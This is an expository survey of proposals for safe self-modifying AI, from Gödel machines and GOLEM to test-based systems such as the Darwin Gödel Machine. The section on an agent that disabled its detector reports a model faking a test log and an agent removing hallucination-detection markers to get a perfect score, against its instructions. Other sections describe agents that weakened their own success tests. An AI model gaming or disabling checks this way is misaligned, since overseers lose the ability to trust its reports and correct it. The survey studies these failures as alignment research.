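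The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but guaranteeing a good result in the real world also requires the relevant axioms to be true. Suppose that the lever overheats and breaks for good after 20 presses in a row. The axioms in the example are still consistent, since a lever that never breaks involves no contradiction, and the proof is still valid. But the new program earns 20 points and then presses a broken lever until step 1,000, whereas the old solver could have earned 70. The machine has also erased the part of itself that might have corrected the mistake.

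A false axiom can do more harm once the machine observes an event that contradicts it. Suppose the axioms state that every press earns a point, and one press at step 150 earns nothing. The machine reads this from its memory and adds it to a proof as a theorem, which contradicts the axioms. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the searcher can now prove a target theorem for any *switchprog*, including one that never presses the lever again. Designers can avoid this contradiction by using probabilities in the axioms, as Schmidhuber suggested. A single failure doesn't contradict an axiom that gives each press a 99.9% chance of earning a point. He thought it might be most realistic to describe the hardware with probabilities too, since real chips make errors, but then no theorem the machine proves is completely certain.

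### Useful by whose measure?

People also asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that gives enormous rewards. He replied that it could change the function only after proving that the change was useful by the *present* function. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation with a proof requirement added, and the requirement protects bad goals as much as good ones.

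Suppose the lever opens a valve, and the designers chose it because they wanted the machine to water a greenhouse. Pressing the lever 695 times floods the greenhouse, but the target theorem is still correct because it is only about points.

Dai raised the problem in an October 2004 email thread called *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. He wrote that if the designers defined the utility function carelessly, the AI would be unable to fix it, and that he didn't see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI. Yudkowsky (2004) replied that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell", but he thought it was hardly fair to hold it against Schmidhuber unless Schmidhuber planned to build the machine.

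### Improvements that the machine ignores

Schmidhuber acknowledged that a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. By Gödel's theorem, there will be truths it can't prove even with unlimited computing power. A real machine will also miss improvements whose proofs don't fit into its time and memory. One can construct environments and utility functions for which it can never prove any target theorem, so it never replaces its initial software.

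This didn't trouble Schmidhuber much, because he thought that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often improve programs without proving anything, by trying a change and keeping it if the results are better. Schmidhuber had done this with his earlier success-story algorithm, which let a learning program modify itself and later undid the changes that hadn't led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the older method had already solved a complex task.

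A Gödel machine can use some evidence of this kind, since it can use its observations in proofs and its axioms include probability theory. It could prove that a change is probably useful given the results of a trial. But its designers would have to supply axioms that connect the results to that probability.

The search for a proof can also take extremely long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of the time equal to its probability. If a program has probability *P* and needs *f* steps to write its proof, the search takes roughly *f*/*P* steps. Suppose each instruction in these programs is one of 16 equally likely kinds. A particular program of 20 instructions then has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁴. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10²⁷ steps, or more than 30 billion years at a billion steps per second.

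The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it has to use the original, slower searcher to find the first such rewrite. Schmidhuber ended his report by asking which useful theorems designers should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them. His optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so designers could also start with one of the newer AI systems that write proofs. That might greatly shorten the search, but it wouldn't help with improvements that have no proof.

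### Steunebrink's attempt to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into working software. He and Schmidhuber published part of this work in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and continued it in 2012. Steunebrink described his progress in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

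One problem he considered solved was how to let a running program inspect and change itself at any time. His system, Sleight, divides a program's operation into tiny blocks and can interrupt it between any two of them, about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. A process can then read and change its own code, variables and list of unfinished tasks. It can easily cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine that runs it.

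Steunebrink also had to decide how deep the self-inspection should go. A program runs on an interpreter, which carries out its instructions. Some earlier researchers had imagined an infinite tower in which each interpreter runs on another, and a program can change any of them. Steunebrink objected that the rules of such a system would be circular or have no foundation. Sleight imitates the tower with one interpreter and a stack of saved states. This suits a Gödel machine, whose proofs need fixed rules about what each instruction does.

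The proofs were much harder. In 2013 Steunebrink was still encoding Sleight's rules of operation inside a program that Sleight itself could run. Automated theorem provers are usually built to reason about things that don't change. In a Gödel machine, the prover is part of the running program it reasons about, so every step changes the subject of the proof and uses up some of the machine's limited time. The prover can work on a frozen copy, but the running program will have changed by the time the prover finishes. Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle.

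He reported no case in which a running machine had proved a rewrite useful and installed it. He was not optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for a superintelligence. He expected that people would have to bring up AI systems more like children, with occasional tests and corrections. He was also working on a different architecture, AERA, that was meant to grow from a small initial program. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the name of Schmidhuber's idea but does not require a proof.

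### Can the machine trust its own later proofs?

Schmidhuber thought that some improvements to the proof searcher would be easy to justify. For example, doubling the speed of one of its subroutines takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so he expected the machine to be able to prove the change worthwhile without calculating the exact gain.

In the 2004 email thread, Yudkowsky explained that finding rewrites twice as fast helps only if the rewrites are good. A machine that repeatedly presses a button that gives it an electric shock doesn't benefit from pressing it twice as fast. He thought that to justify a new verifier, the machine would have to prove that whatever the verifier accepts is true. If the new verifier uses the same axioms, this is the soundness schema, which Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving.

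Goertzel and Dai thought he was asking for too much. Goertzel suggested proving only that whatever the new verifier accepts is either true or something the old verifier would have accepted. Dai thought it would be enough to prove that both verifiers accept exactly the same theorems. A machine might well be able to prove either claim, but the target theorem requires a proof of higher utility, and two equivalent verifiers could be equally wrong.

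Dai then proposed choosing the axioms so that proving a new verifier equivalent and faster would also count as proving higher utility. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, since he knew of no formal system for reasoning about the expected utility of a theorem prover. Nine years later, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he still called Schmidhuber's criterion for switching "underspecified".

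Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyzed the difficulty in a formal model. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever program called a "suggester" that it doesn't fully trust. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the fallback. This agent is essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback is to remain the same machine and search again at the next step.

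Both sides of the target theorem cause problems. The left side is the value of switching to the new program. If that program is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, its value depends on the rewrites it will later accept, so the old machine runs into the Löbian obstacle.

The right side is the value of staying the same. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they aren't, it could later prove a target theorem for any program, and by luck it might install the best one possible. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that, because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any action is strictly better than staying the same.

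That conclusion is too broad. The proof in the lever example covers even the luckiest case, in which the searcher finds the best imaginable program at the earliest possible moment, and waiting is still 18 points worse. The new program also doesn't prove anything, so its value doesn't depend on whether later proofs are sound.

A small rewrite can also pass if it takes effect before any other rewrite could and changes nothing afterwards. Suppose the machine could add one press at step 315, in an idle moment, without affecting the search. The searcher would later find the same rewrites, good or bad, with or without the extra press, so the patched machine is one point ahead in every case. Schmidhuber's example of a hungry agent is similar. At 8 p.m. its fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should set off now, and leave its exact route and tomorrow's plans for later.

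These exceptions don't cover long-term self-improvement, in which each version gets better at finding the next. Such a machine may be far from the highest possible reward, and rewriting its searcher changes which later rewrites it will find. Fallenstein and Soares showed that the natural argument for trusting those rewrites fails. They did not rule out other arguments, but nobody has shown how a Gödel machine could justify a long series of such changes.

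Schmidhuber does not appear to have published a direct reply to their paper. His general answer about later rewrites was that the first proof covers them all, but this only describes what the proof must establish and doesn't show that the machine can find it. His other answer was that the machine ignores improvements it can't prove. That is consistent with the criticism, since his theorem is about the rewrites a machine makes, and the Löbian obstacle may leave it with very few to make. This matters for the larger claims about the design. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber presented such machines as, in a certain sense, a formal version of I. J. Good's 1965 remarks about an intelligence explosion, and an explosion would need many rewrites of the kind that is hard to prove useful.

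The machine can avoid the problem on the right side of the theorem by comparing each rewrite with doing nothing, as Fallenstein and Soares's agent can, instead of with continuing its search. But then it loses global optimality, because a rewrite that is better than doing nothing may be far worse than one it would have found by searching longer.

Yudkowsky had sketched a different repair in 2004. The machine would evaluate most rewrites by their expected utility, assuming that its verifier is correct. It would evaluate a new verifier by checking whether the old one would also accept every proof that the new one accepts. He warned that he hadn't formalised the idea and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw. The machine could also no longer rewrite all of itself, because some parts, such as the connection between the verifier and the rest of the program, would have to stay fixed forever.

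## A fixed core that supervises a self-modifying system

Yudkowsky's 2004 repair for the Gödel machine would have left a few of its parts permanently fixed. Goertzel based an entire design on a similar restriction. In March 2010 he described an AI in which a small fixed core finds, evaluates and installs replacements for everything else. The core can be short and simple however complicated the other parts become.

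When Goertzel described the problem to a friend, she said that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. He took this as a joke until he noticed that his design already had such a part. He first called the design the Chinese Parent Meta-Architecture, and nine days later, in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, he renamed it GOLEM, for "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture". Designers could wrap GOLEM around various AI systems. OpenCog, for example, could supply the first versions of the parts that change.

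### What stays fixed and what can change

| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal | No, it sits outside the system |
| Historical repository | Stores past actions, internal states and observations | No, but its records grow |
| Operating program | Controls what the system does now | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a candidate operating program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
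| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well by a given measure | Yes |
| Tester | Checks candidate predictors against the stored history | No |
| Metaprogram | Runs the searches, chooses the winners and divides computing time between searches | No |

Suppose GOLEM runs the dam, and its operating program opens the gate whenever the river reaches a certain mark. It might replace that program as follows:

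1. The metaprogram has the searcher look for a better operating program. The searcher finds one that reads rain gauges upstream and opens the gate earlier.
2. The predictor estimates the results. The old program has a 90% chance of keeping the town dry and the reservoir full, a 5% chance of keeping the town dry but leaving the reservoir low, and a 5% chance of a flood. For the new program, the chances are 80%, 19% and 1%.
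3. The goal evaluator scores these three futures at 1, 0.8 and 0.
4. The old program's expected score is 0.94 and the new one's is 0.952, so the metaprogram installs the new one.

Unlike a Gödel machine, GOLEM needs no proof at any step.

Different components evaluate the other replaceable parts. The tester scores a new predictor by how well it would have forecast events already in the repository. The metaprogram scores a new searcher by the quality of the programs it finds, as rated by the predictor.

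The goal protects the core. The evaluator scores the machine's internal state as well as the outside world, and Goertzel assumed that the goal includes keeping the architecture intact. Suppose the searcher finds a program that controls floods even better but overwrites the metaprogram to free some memory. The predictor forecasts both effects, and the evaluator lowers its score for that future because the metaprogram is gone. This penalty must be larger than the gain from better flood control. If losing the metaprogram lowers the score by 0.01 and the better flood control raises it by 0.02, GOLEM will remove part of its own core.

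GOLEM largely avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the operating program doesn't have to approve its successor. The same core evaluates every candidate, and people outside the machine produce any proof about the core. But the predictor must still estimate what a very capable operating program would do, including whether it would build another AI that the core doesn't supervise.

### A conjecture without a published proof

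Goertzel conjectured that such a system would keep its architecture while trying to maximise its goal, assuming that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He thought this could "very likely" be proved, and that researchers could then strengthen the theorem by fixing less of the machine in advance.

Goertzel acknowledged that the first assumption contains most of the difficulty of building a friendly AI. A correct evaluator has to rate how good any future would be, including ones nobody has imagined, and designers would somehow have to build human values into it.

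The assumptions also leave out the predictor. A predictor that fits twenty years of river records perfectly may be badly wrong about an operating program that does something new. The metaprogram could then install a program that destroys the core, even though the evaluator worked and nobody touched the hardware. Without a further assumption about the predictor, a proof could show only that GOLEM *tries* to keep its architecture, given its predictions.

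Another wording of Goertzel's definition also counts a system as "steadfast" if it stops acting altogether. This makes the conjecture easier to satisfy because the core could shut the machine down whenever it found no acceptable program. However, a steadfast system in this sense is less useful to a town that depends on the machine to open the gate.

Goertzel got partway through a proof before more practical work distracted him. He then sketched some proofs in the margins of a book, but he called the theorems "pretty weak" and wasn't sure when he would type them up. The journal version, *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), presents "an informal but careful argument" that the design may be able to preserve its goals, which is weaker than a theorem. Goertzel (2008) had also warned readers that his earlier paper on goal drift, though full of mathematical language, contained only speculative ideas "without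 any real proof".

### Can a simple program judge a clever one?

Goertzel wanted the evaluator to be a narrow AI, a program that does one job. An AGI evaluator would need something else to keep its own goals steady. On a mailing list, Abram Demski, later a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, asked whether a narrow program could do the job. Goertzel replied that the evaluator would basically be a giant simulation engine that estimates how likely each state of the world is if a given program runs. It might need very advanced technology, but it wouldn't need motives or choose its own actions.

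This answer works better for forecasting outcomes than for judging them. A simulation might correctly predict that in ten years most people will spend their evenings talking to machines, but judging whether that is good would still require some standard.

A second AGI could improve the first one's evaluator, but the second would have an evaluator too, and so on until some AGI's evaluator was simple enough to need no such help. Likewise, if designers build the evaluator as another GOLEM, it needs its own evaluator, which Goertzel called the "Chinese Grandparent". The series has to end with something other than a GOLEM, such as a person, hard-wired code or an average of many people's values. Adding more evaluators doesn't remove the difficulty, because they all take their standard from the one at the end.

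If the first evaluator follows people's current values, it may not stay fixed either. Goertzel expected a superhuman AI to change what people want, which would then change the AI's goal, and the two would keep developing together in an unpredictable direction.

Goertzel changed the design in response to Demski's suggestions. The new version keeps the slow original evaluator, and the searcher learns faster programs that predict the evaluator's scores. Because the searcher's only aim in this task is to match those scores, Goertzel thought the change wouldn't encourage wireheading, in which an AI manipulates the signal that measures its success.

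The change makes the evaluator faster without improving its judgement, and it creates another risk. Suppose a fast imitation wrongly gives the highest score to one harmful program in 10,000, and the searcher tries a million harmful programs along with many good ones. About 100 harmful programs get the highest score, and the metaprogram may well pick one. The metaprogram could have the slow evaluator check the winner, but only if the check can finish before the river rises.

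### Does real intelligence need changeable goals?

Mike Tintner, another member of the mailing list, objected that a steadfast AGI was a contradiction. People go from religion to atheism or from selfishness to altruism, and he thought a system incapable of such conversions would be "just another dressed-up narrow AI".

Goertzel asked him to imagine a man whose only goal is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. The god tells him to do new science, invent things and make works of art, and comments on how well he is doing. The man can be very creative, although all his creativity serves the god. The god corresponds to GOLEM's evaluator, and the man to the rest of the system.

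Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, including some that are physically possible to build. If he is right, there is no contradiction in a steadfast AGI. But a fixed goal could still be a bad idea, because the man on the mountain may do brilliant science for the god without ever asking whether the god deserves to be served.

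### Goertzel turns against the fixed core

In March 2010 Goertzel thought his design was "not extraordinarily impractical". By October, in his essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called it "horribly computationally inefficient" compared with OpenCog. He still considered it a possible path to provably safe AGI, and closer to that aim than anything the Singularity Institute's researchers had made public.

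If the searcher proposes 10,000 operating programs and the predictor simulates 1,000 futures for each, at one minute per simulation, a single replacement would take 19 years. A better searcher would propose fewer bad candidates, but GOLEM has to use its current searcher to find a better one.

Goertzel also cited his work on GOLEM as one reason he suspected that efficient intelligence needs some unpredictability. A system can act unpredictably and still have predictable goals, just as a chess player who thinks for another minute may choose a different move but still tries to win. But unpredictability is a particular problem for GOLEM because its core chooses operating programs by forecasting their results. If the forecasts are too vague, a dangerous program and a safe one may get nearly the same score.

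By 2024 Goertzel had rejected fixed cores for any AGI at or above human level. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argued that the adaptable parts of such a system would often find ways around the fixed ones. The system could also ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change its "unchangeable" parts. He was no more hopeful about having one AI guard another. These objections count against GOLEM's hardware assumption, since someone might tamper with the machine at its request. GOLEM's goal is supposed to give it a reason not to ask, but that again depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to losing the core.

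He proposed metagoals instead, which are goals about how the AI's other goals may change. In the simplest version, each change to the goals must be smaller than the last by at least some constant factor. If the first change has size 8 and the factor is ½, the later ones are at most 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the total never exceeds 16. The AI can't alter the metagoal or the way it measures change, so even this version has a small fixed core. More complicated versions allow both to change gradually.

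Goertzel then argued, without a rigorous proof, that the metagoal would make the whole system converge to one stable pattern of goals and behaviour from any starting point. This would be an unusual kind of goal preservation, because two copies of the AI, one told to cure patients and the other to poison them, would eventually have the same pattern of goals.

Goertzel's essay *Goals That Grow Back*, written around the time of the AGI-26 conference, added self-repair. In his terms, an AI securely possesses a goal if it would rebuild the goal from its memories and habits after someone deleted the sentence that states it. He wanted to combine this repair with a gate that checks deliberate rewrites, because repair fails when an approved rewrite changes too much at once, and a gate doesn't stop goals from fading through forgetting or damage.

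With both, total drift stays limited if repair keeps up with disruption. Suppose each round of rewrites and damage moves the AI one unit away from its goal, and repair then halves the distance. After repair, the AI is never more than one unit away. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.9 units per round, the AI is 100 units away after a thousand rounds. Goertzel said that a companion paper contained the theorems and that the experiments were still to come.

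A reader objected that this mechanism measures only the distance from the established goal, so it would respond to a justified correction the same way it responds to damage. If the programmers deleted a mistaken goal, the AI might restore it.

### Supervision between generations

Omohundro proposed "safe-AI scaffolding", which uses a series of systems instead of one permanent core. People first build limited systems and prove them safe, for example by proving that they run only on certain hardware and shut down under stated conditions. These systems then help people design a more capable generation and prove it safe too. He compared this to the wooden frame that supports a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself.

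If people check each generation's proof with a simple program before they switch the next one on, no AI has to guarantee that its successor's future proofs are sound. People can also correct the specification between generations, whereas GOLEM relies on one evaluator from the start. But checking takes time. One new generation a month for ten years makes 120 generations, and if each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a disastrous mistake, the total risk is about 11%. That is far lower than over a billion rewrites, but a competitor's AI that rewrites itself every minute would keep changing between the monthly checks.

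### Would a fixed level make the proofs easier?

A commenter on Demski's more recent tiling research suggested assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, general enough for the AI it produces to become very powerful. The commenter thought current deep learning roughly fits this description, since the training procedure stays the same while it adjusts the network. A test harness that stays fixed while a language model rewrites the code around it is another example. With a fixed meta level, researchers would need guarantees about one known procedure rather than every procedure an AI might invent.

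Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach because he thought results about probabilistic agents could be strong enough, with less suspicious solutions. But he asked how anyone would become confident that such an AI wasn't fully self-improving. If nobody understands the algorithms that training produces, they may include an inner agent with its own views about self-improvement. That agent might write a new AI that the training procedure never modifies. Demski also thought interesting learning systems would converge too slowly for a guarantee about their final state to be much use.

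The commenter replied that a good guarantee would already imply that such inner agents were contained. That is true, but researchers must then prove the containment before they can rely on the fixed level.

Demski thinks tiling matters even to designers who don't intend to let their AI modify itself. If the AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never can. He would rather build constraints that the AI would choose to keep.

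## Testing self-modifications instead of proving them

Before GOLEM installs a candidate program, it forecasts what the program would do. A simpler method is to run the candidate on some tasks and keep it if it does well.

Goertzel's 2010 plan to build and study early AGIs relied on this kind of evidence. In their 2012 paper, he and Pitt wanted to give young AGIs ethical teaching suited to their stage of development and to keep the early rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

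Steunebrink reached a similar view after trying to build a Gödel machine. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes a system whose designers constrained its architecture to avoid the Gödel machine's enormous search through proofs. Instead, they gave it a kind of curiosity, so that it actively looks for ways to improve its own knowledge. In 2016 Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed growing self-improving systems through education. They complained that work on proofs starts with an agent and a finished candidate rewrite, without explaining where the candidate came from or how the agent became able to judge it. They wanted a theory of tests that would let teachers gauge how well a system understands its lessons, and so control its growth.

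Tests give weaker assurance than proofs. If each test is an independent sample of the situations the AI will later face, and *n* tests in a row find no failures, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure would put that limit at about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a billion, the figure in Yudkowsky's argument, would take about three billion tests of every rewrite, all without a failure. Yudkowsky also doubted that the AI's later situations would resemble the tests, as this calculation assumes.

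### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models that write code made it possible to try the idea on a real self-modifying program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice. Even a change that seems certain to help, such as giving a coding agent an extra tool, may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another. Their machine tests each change instead of requiring the Gödel machine's proof.

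Each agent in the machine is Python code wrapped around a language model. The code contains the model's instructions, tools and routines. The model's weights are frozen, and only the code evolves. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

The machine stores its agents in an archive, which at the start contains only the first one. Each round then goes like this:

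1. The machine picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

The machine is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few working children. Under its formula, an agent that solves half of its tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to be chosen as an agent that solves a fifth and has no children. Every agent has some chance of being chosen unless its score is perfect.

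This gate is much looser than the Gödel machine's, because a child that does worse than its parent can still pass. About half of the agents in the main experiment passed. Zhang and colleagues wanted a loose gate because a worse agent can lead to better descendants. Two ancestors of their best agent scored lower than their own parents.

The machine ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot it has to write programs in several languages. Because testing is expensive, a new agent on SWE-bench started with 10 tasks and got 50 more if it could still edit code. It got another 140 only if it had solved over 40% and ranked among the top two. The table compares the full machine with three simplified versions.

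| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system scored 50%, compared with 39% when the original agent did all the editing, which is the evidence that agents became better at improving agents. The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad edit became the starting point for everything that followed. Many of the useful changes were mundane, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, about twice as much as a run without self-improvement or without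 the archive.

Some of the gain on Polyglot was probably luck. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that the machine used for selection, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. Any gate that favours high scores has this problem. If a system creates 80 agents, each with a 40% chance of solving any given task, and tests them on 60 tasks, the best will score about 55% by chance.

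Still, much of the improvement was real, because it carried over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent's code. The Polyglot agent's gains carried over less well. It had evolved with a different model, and with either Claude model its code raised the score by only about one percentage point.

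The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the rules for its archive or for choosing parents, so it has a small fixed core, as GOLEM does. But GOLEM's core is supposed to rate how good a future would be, while this one counts solved programming tasks. That doesn't test friendliness, and an agent that wrote excellent code for a malicious purpose would score just as well. Zhang and colleagues expect better coders to be better at self-modification because editing an agent is itself a coding task. Coding skill has no such link to concern for people. They acknowledged that if the benchmarks miss properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, and found no harmful behaviour in the main experiments.

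### An agent that disabled its detector

When its input became very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and result instead of using the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the machine with university researchers, describes a case in which the model faked a log of tests it had never run. The log then became part of the model's input, so the model later treated its code as having passed them.

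Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to correct this habit. The code around the model wrote special markers into the record whenever a tool actually ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool. An agent scored up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model.

After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting imaginary results from the output. Another, only two modifications away from the original, had reached a perfect 2 by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The model could still imitate tools, but its imitations no longer contained the markers the detector looked for.

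The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which made this sort of cheating less common but didn't prevent it. They caught the cheat because the archive records every change and people can read it, but people could not read through the changes of a machine that rewrites itself a billion times.

This is a small example of the problem Yudkowsky saw with tripwires, which an AI has to preserve when it rewrites itself. The agent needn't have intended to deceive anyone. A search that keeps whatever scores well will keep a broken detector if it scores well, just as the gate for the painkiller pump accepted a lethal program that met its specification.

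### Certificates and a fixed error budget

Even a sound test will sometimes pass a useless edit by luck. If a test passes useless edits 5% of the time and the system proposes a hundred of them, about five will get through. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), by a group at the bank JPMorgan Chase, presents a design called SEA that is meant to limit the total. SEA gives the system one error budget for its whole lifetime and records a certificate against that budget for every edit it accepts. A 5% budget could, for instance, allow a 2.5% risk of error on one edit, 1.25% on the next, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5%, though SEA uses a different schedule.

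Ordinary statistical tests assume a number of trials fixed in advance, but a self-modifying agent checks its results constantly and could stop as soon as they happened to look good. SEA therefore uses *anytime-valid* tests, which remain valid however often the agent checks.

Such a test can work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1. On each task where the old and new versions get different results, she bets half her money at even odds that the new version did better. If the edit is useless, the bets are fair, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A gate that is allowed a 5% risk of accepting a useless edit can therefore accept the edit once she reaches $20, which takes at least eight wins. If the allowed risk is only 0.1%, the gate must wait until she reaches $1,000, which takes at least 18 wins. This turns the martingale that Steinhardt suggested to Fallenstein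 in 2013 into a procedure that a program can run.

SEA also limits what can change. It freezes the base model, steers it with a small adapter, and lets the agent edit the code around it. The controllers that run the gates are separate from these parts. As the paper points out, a gate can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces, so SEA also has to help the model produce better ones. It does this partly by having the model write tests from a bug's description. A test counts only if the unrepaired code fails it. SEA uses the official tests only for the final measurement, which makes them harder to game.

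On 52 tasks from SWE-bench, SEA's additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 for GLM 5.2, a strong model, and from 29 to 34 for a GPT model. The choice of base model made a bigger difference than anything SEA added. Each result comes from a single run. If every outcome were a coin flip, the total would typically vary by three or four tasks between runs. Real outcomes are less random than that, but a gain of four or five tasks needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper leaves replication for later work.

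SEA's certificates also rest on theorems that assume the data and the evaluator don't depend on the learner, but a self-modifying agent helps to produce both. The paper claims no new theorem for this case and treats whether the guarantees still hold as an open conjecture. The experiments also never trained the adapter's weights, though the design allows for it. And the budget limits only mistakes about whatever the gate measures, which here was success at repairing software. An edit that made the agent better at programming but worse at serving people could therefore receive a valid certificate.

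### Measuring drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure alignment as well as skill. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning (weighted 0.38), overall statistical pattern (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12) of a system's outputs. Self-modification stops if the index passes 0.44, if the system breaks all of its fixed constraints in one cycle, or if it seems too likely to undo earlier gains.

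The test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three kinds of task, with 63 tasks of each kind and up to 20 improvement cycles per task.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations in the bottom row, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims, yet average drift on those tasks stayed well under the threshold. The separate constraint checks caught the fabrications, which barely showed in the index. The constraints that were never violated were easy for a program to check, such as whether code is valid Python.

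Other reasons for caution are that Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and thresholds with only 18 tasks, and that drift tended to rise over the cycles in 68 of the 189 main tasks. They also give inconsistent figures for how many tasks settled within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Their count, 173 of 189, matches the higher figure.

More importantly, the index measures drift in outputs, which may not match drift in goals. If the dam computer's goal changed to only keeping the reservoir full, it might behave exactly as before through a dry summer, and the index would stay low until the first flood. A justified correction, though, might change its outputs a great deal. The experiment also ran its cycles separately on each task, so it didn't test the case that worried Yudkowsky, a long chain in which one version passes an altered goal to the next.

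### When the test itself is wrong

Testing an edit is usually much better than trusting it. *VERSE* (2026) compares two runs in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the code around a coding agent. Only one run had a tool for testing drafts on real tasks before submitting them. In the other, the model submitted a cache that returned out-of-date results for repeated commands, and then another edit, without testing either on a task. Reruns confirmed three more broken tasks. The model in that run became increasingly cautious and eventually discarded its edits, while the model with the tool worked on better ways of testing.

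But sometimes the AI has to supply the test itself. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that improve robot-control programs through practice and save what they learn for later. In one condition the agent had no outside judge, so it had to write its own program for detecting success. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, calibrated its detector on sixteen attempts at placing objects in a simulator. Three attempts had failed, and in all three nothing had moved, so the sample included no case where an object moved but ended up in the wrong place.

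The detector reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The robot also used its verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent had saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup but without that detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

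The 91% comes from one run in a simulator, so it isn't an estimate of how often such detectors fail in general. The run does show how much harm a shared flaw can do. The mistake could only have been made once, in the first session, but it led to hundreds of wrong verdicts. Sixteen attempts were far too few to rule out such a flaw.

An agent can also make its own test easier without altering the evaluator. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on physical robots, an outside evaluator judged the results, but the agent had to reset the scene after each attempt. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six runs achieved this, but only one of them then succeeded on all ten scenes that a human operator had set up, and two succeeded on just four. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice attempts started with the block turned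 by more than 90°, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. This is a problem for any plan to raise an AI through staged tests, because an AI that sets up its own practice may reach the next stage without having met the hard cases.

Even a sound test may stop working after bad changes get through. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that revises its own instructions for spotting faked medical images, and accepts a revision after comparing results with and without it. One batch of accepted changes reversed the system's judgements. From then on it scored near zero both with and without each new revision, so the test could no longer separate good revisions from bad ones. The remedy was to count a round's result only if the system without the revision could still reproduce at least 70% of the answers known to be correct.

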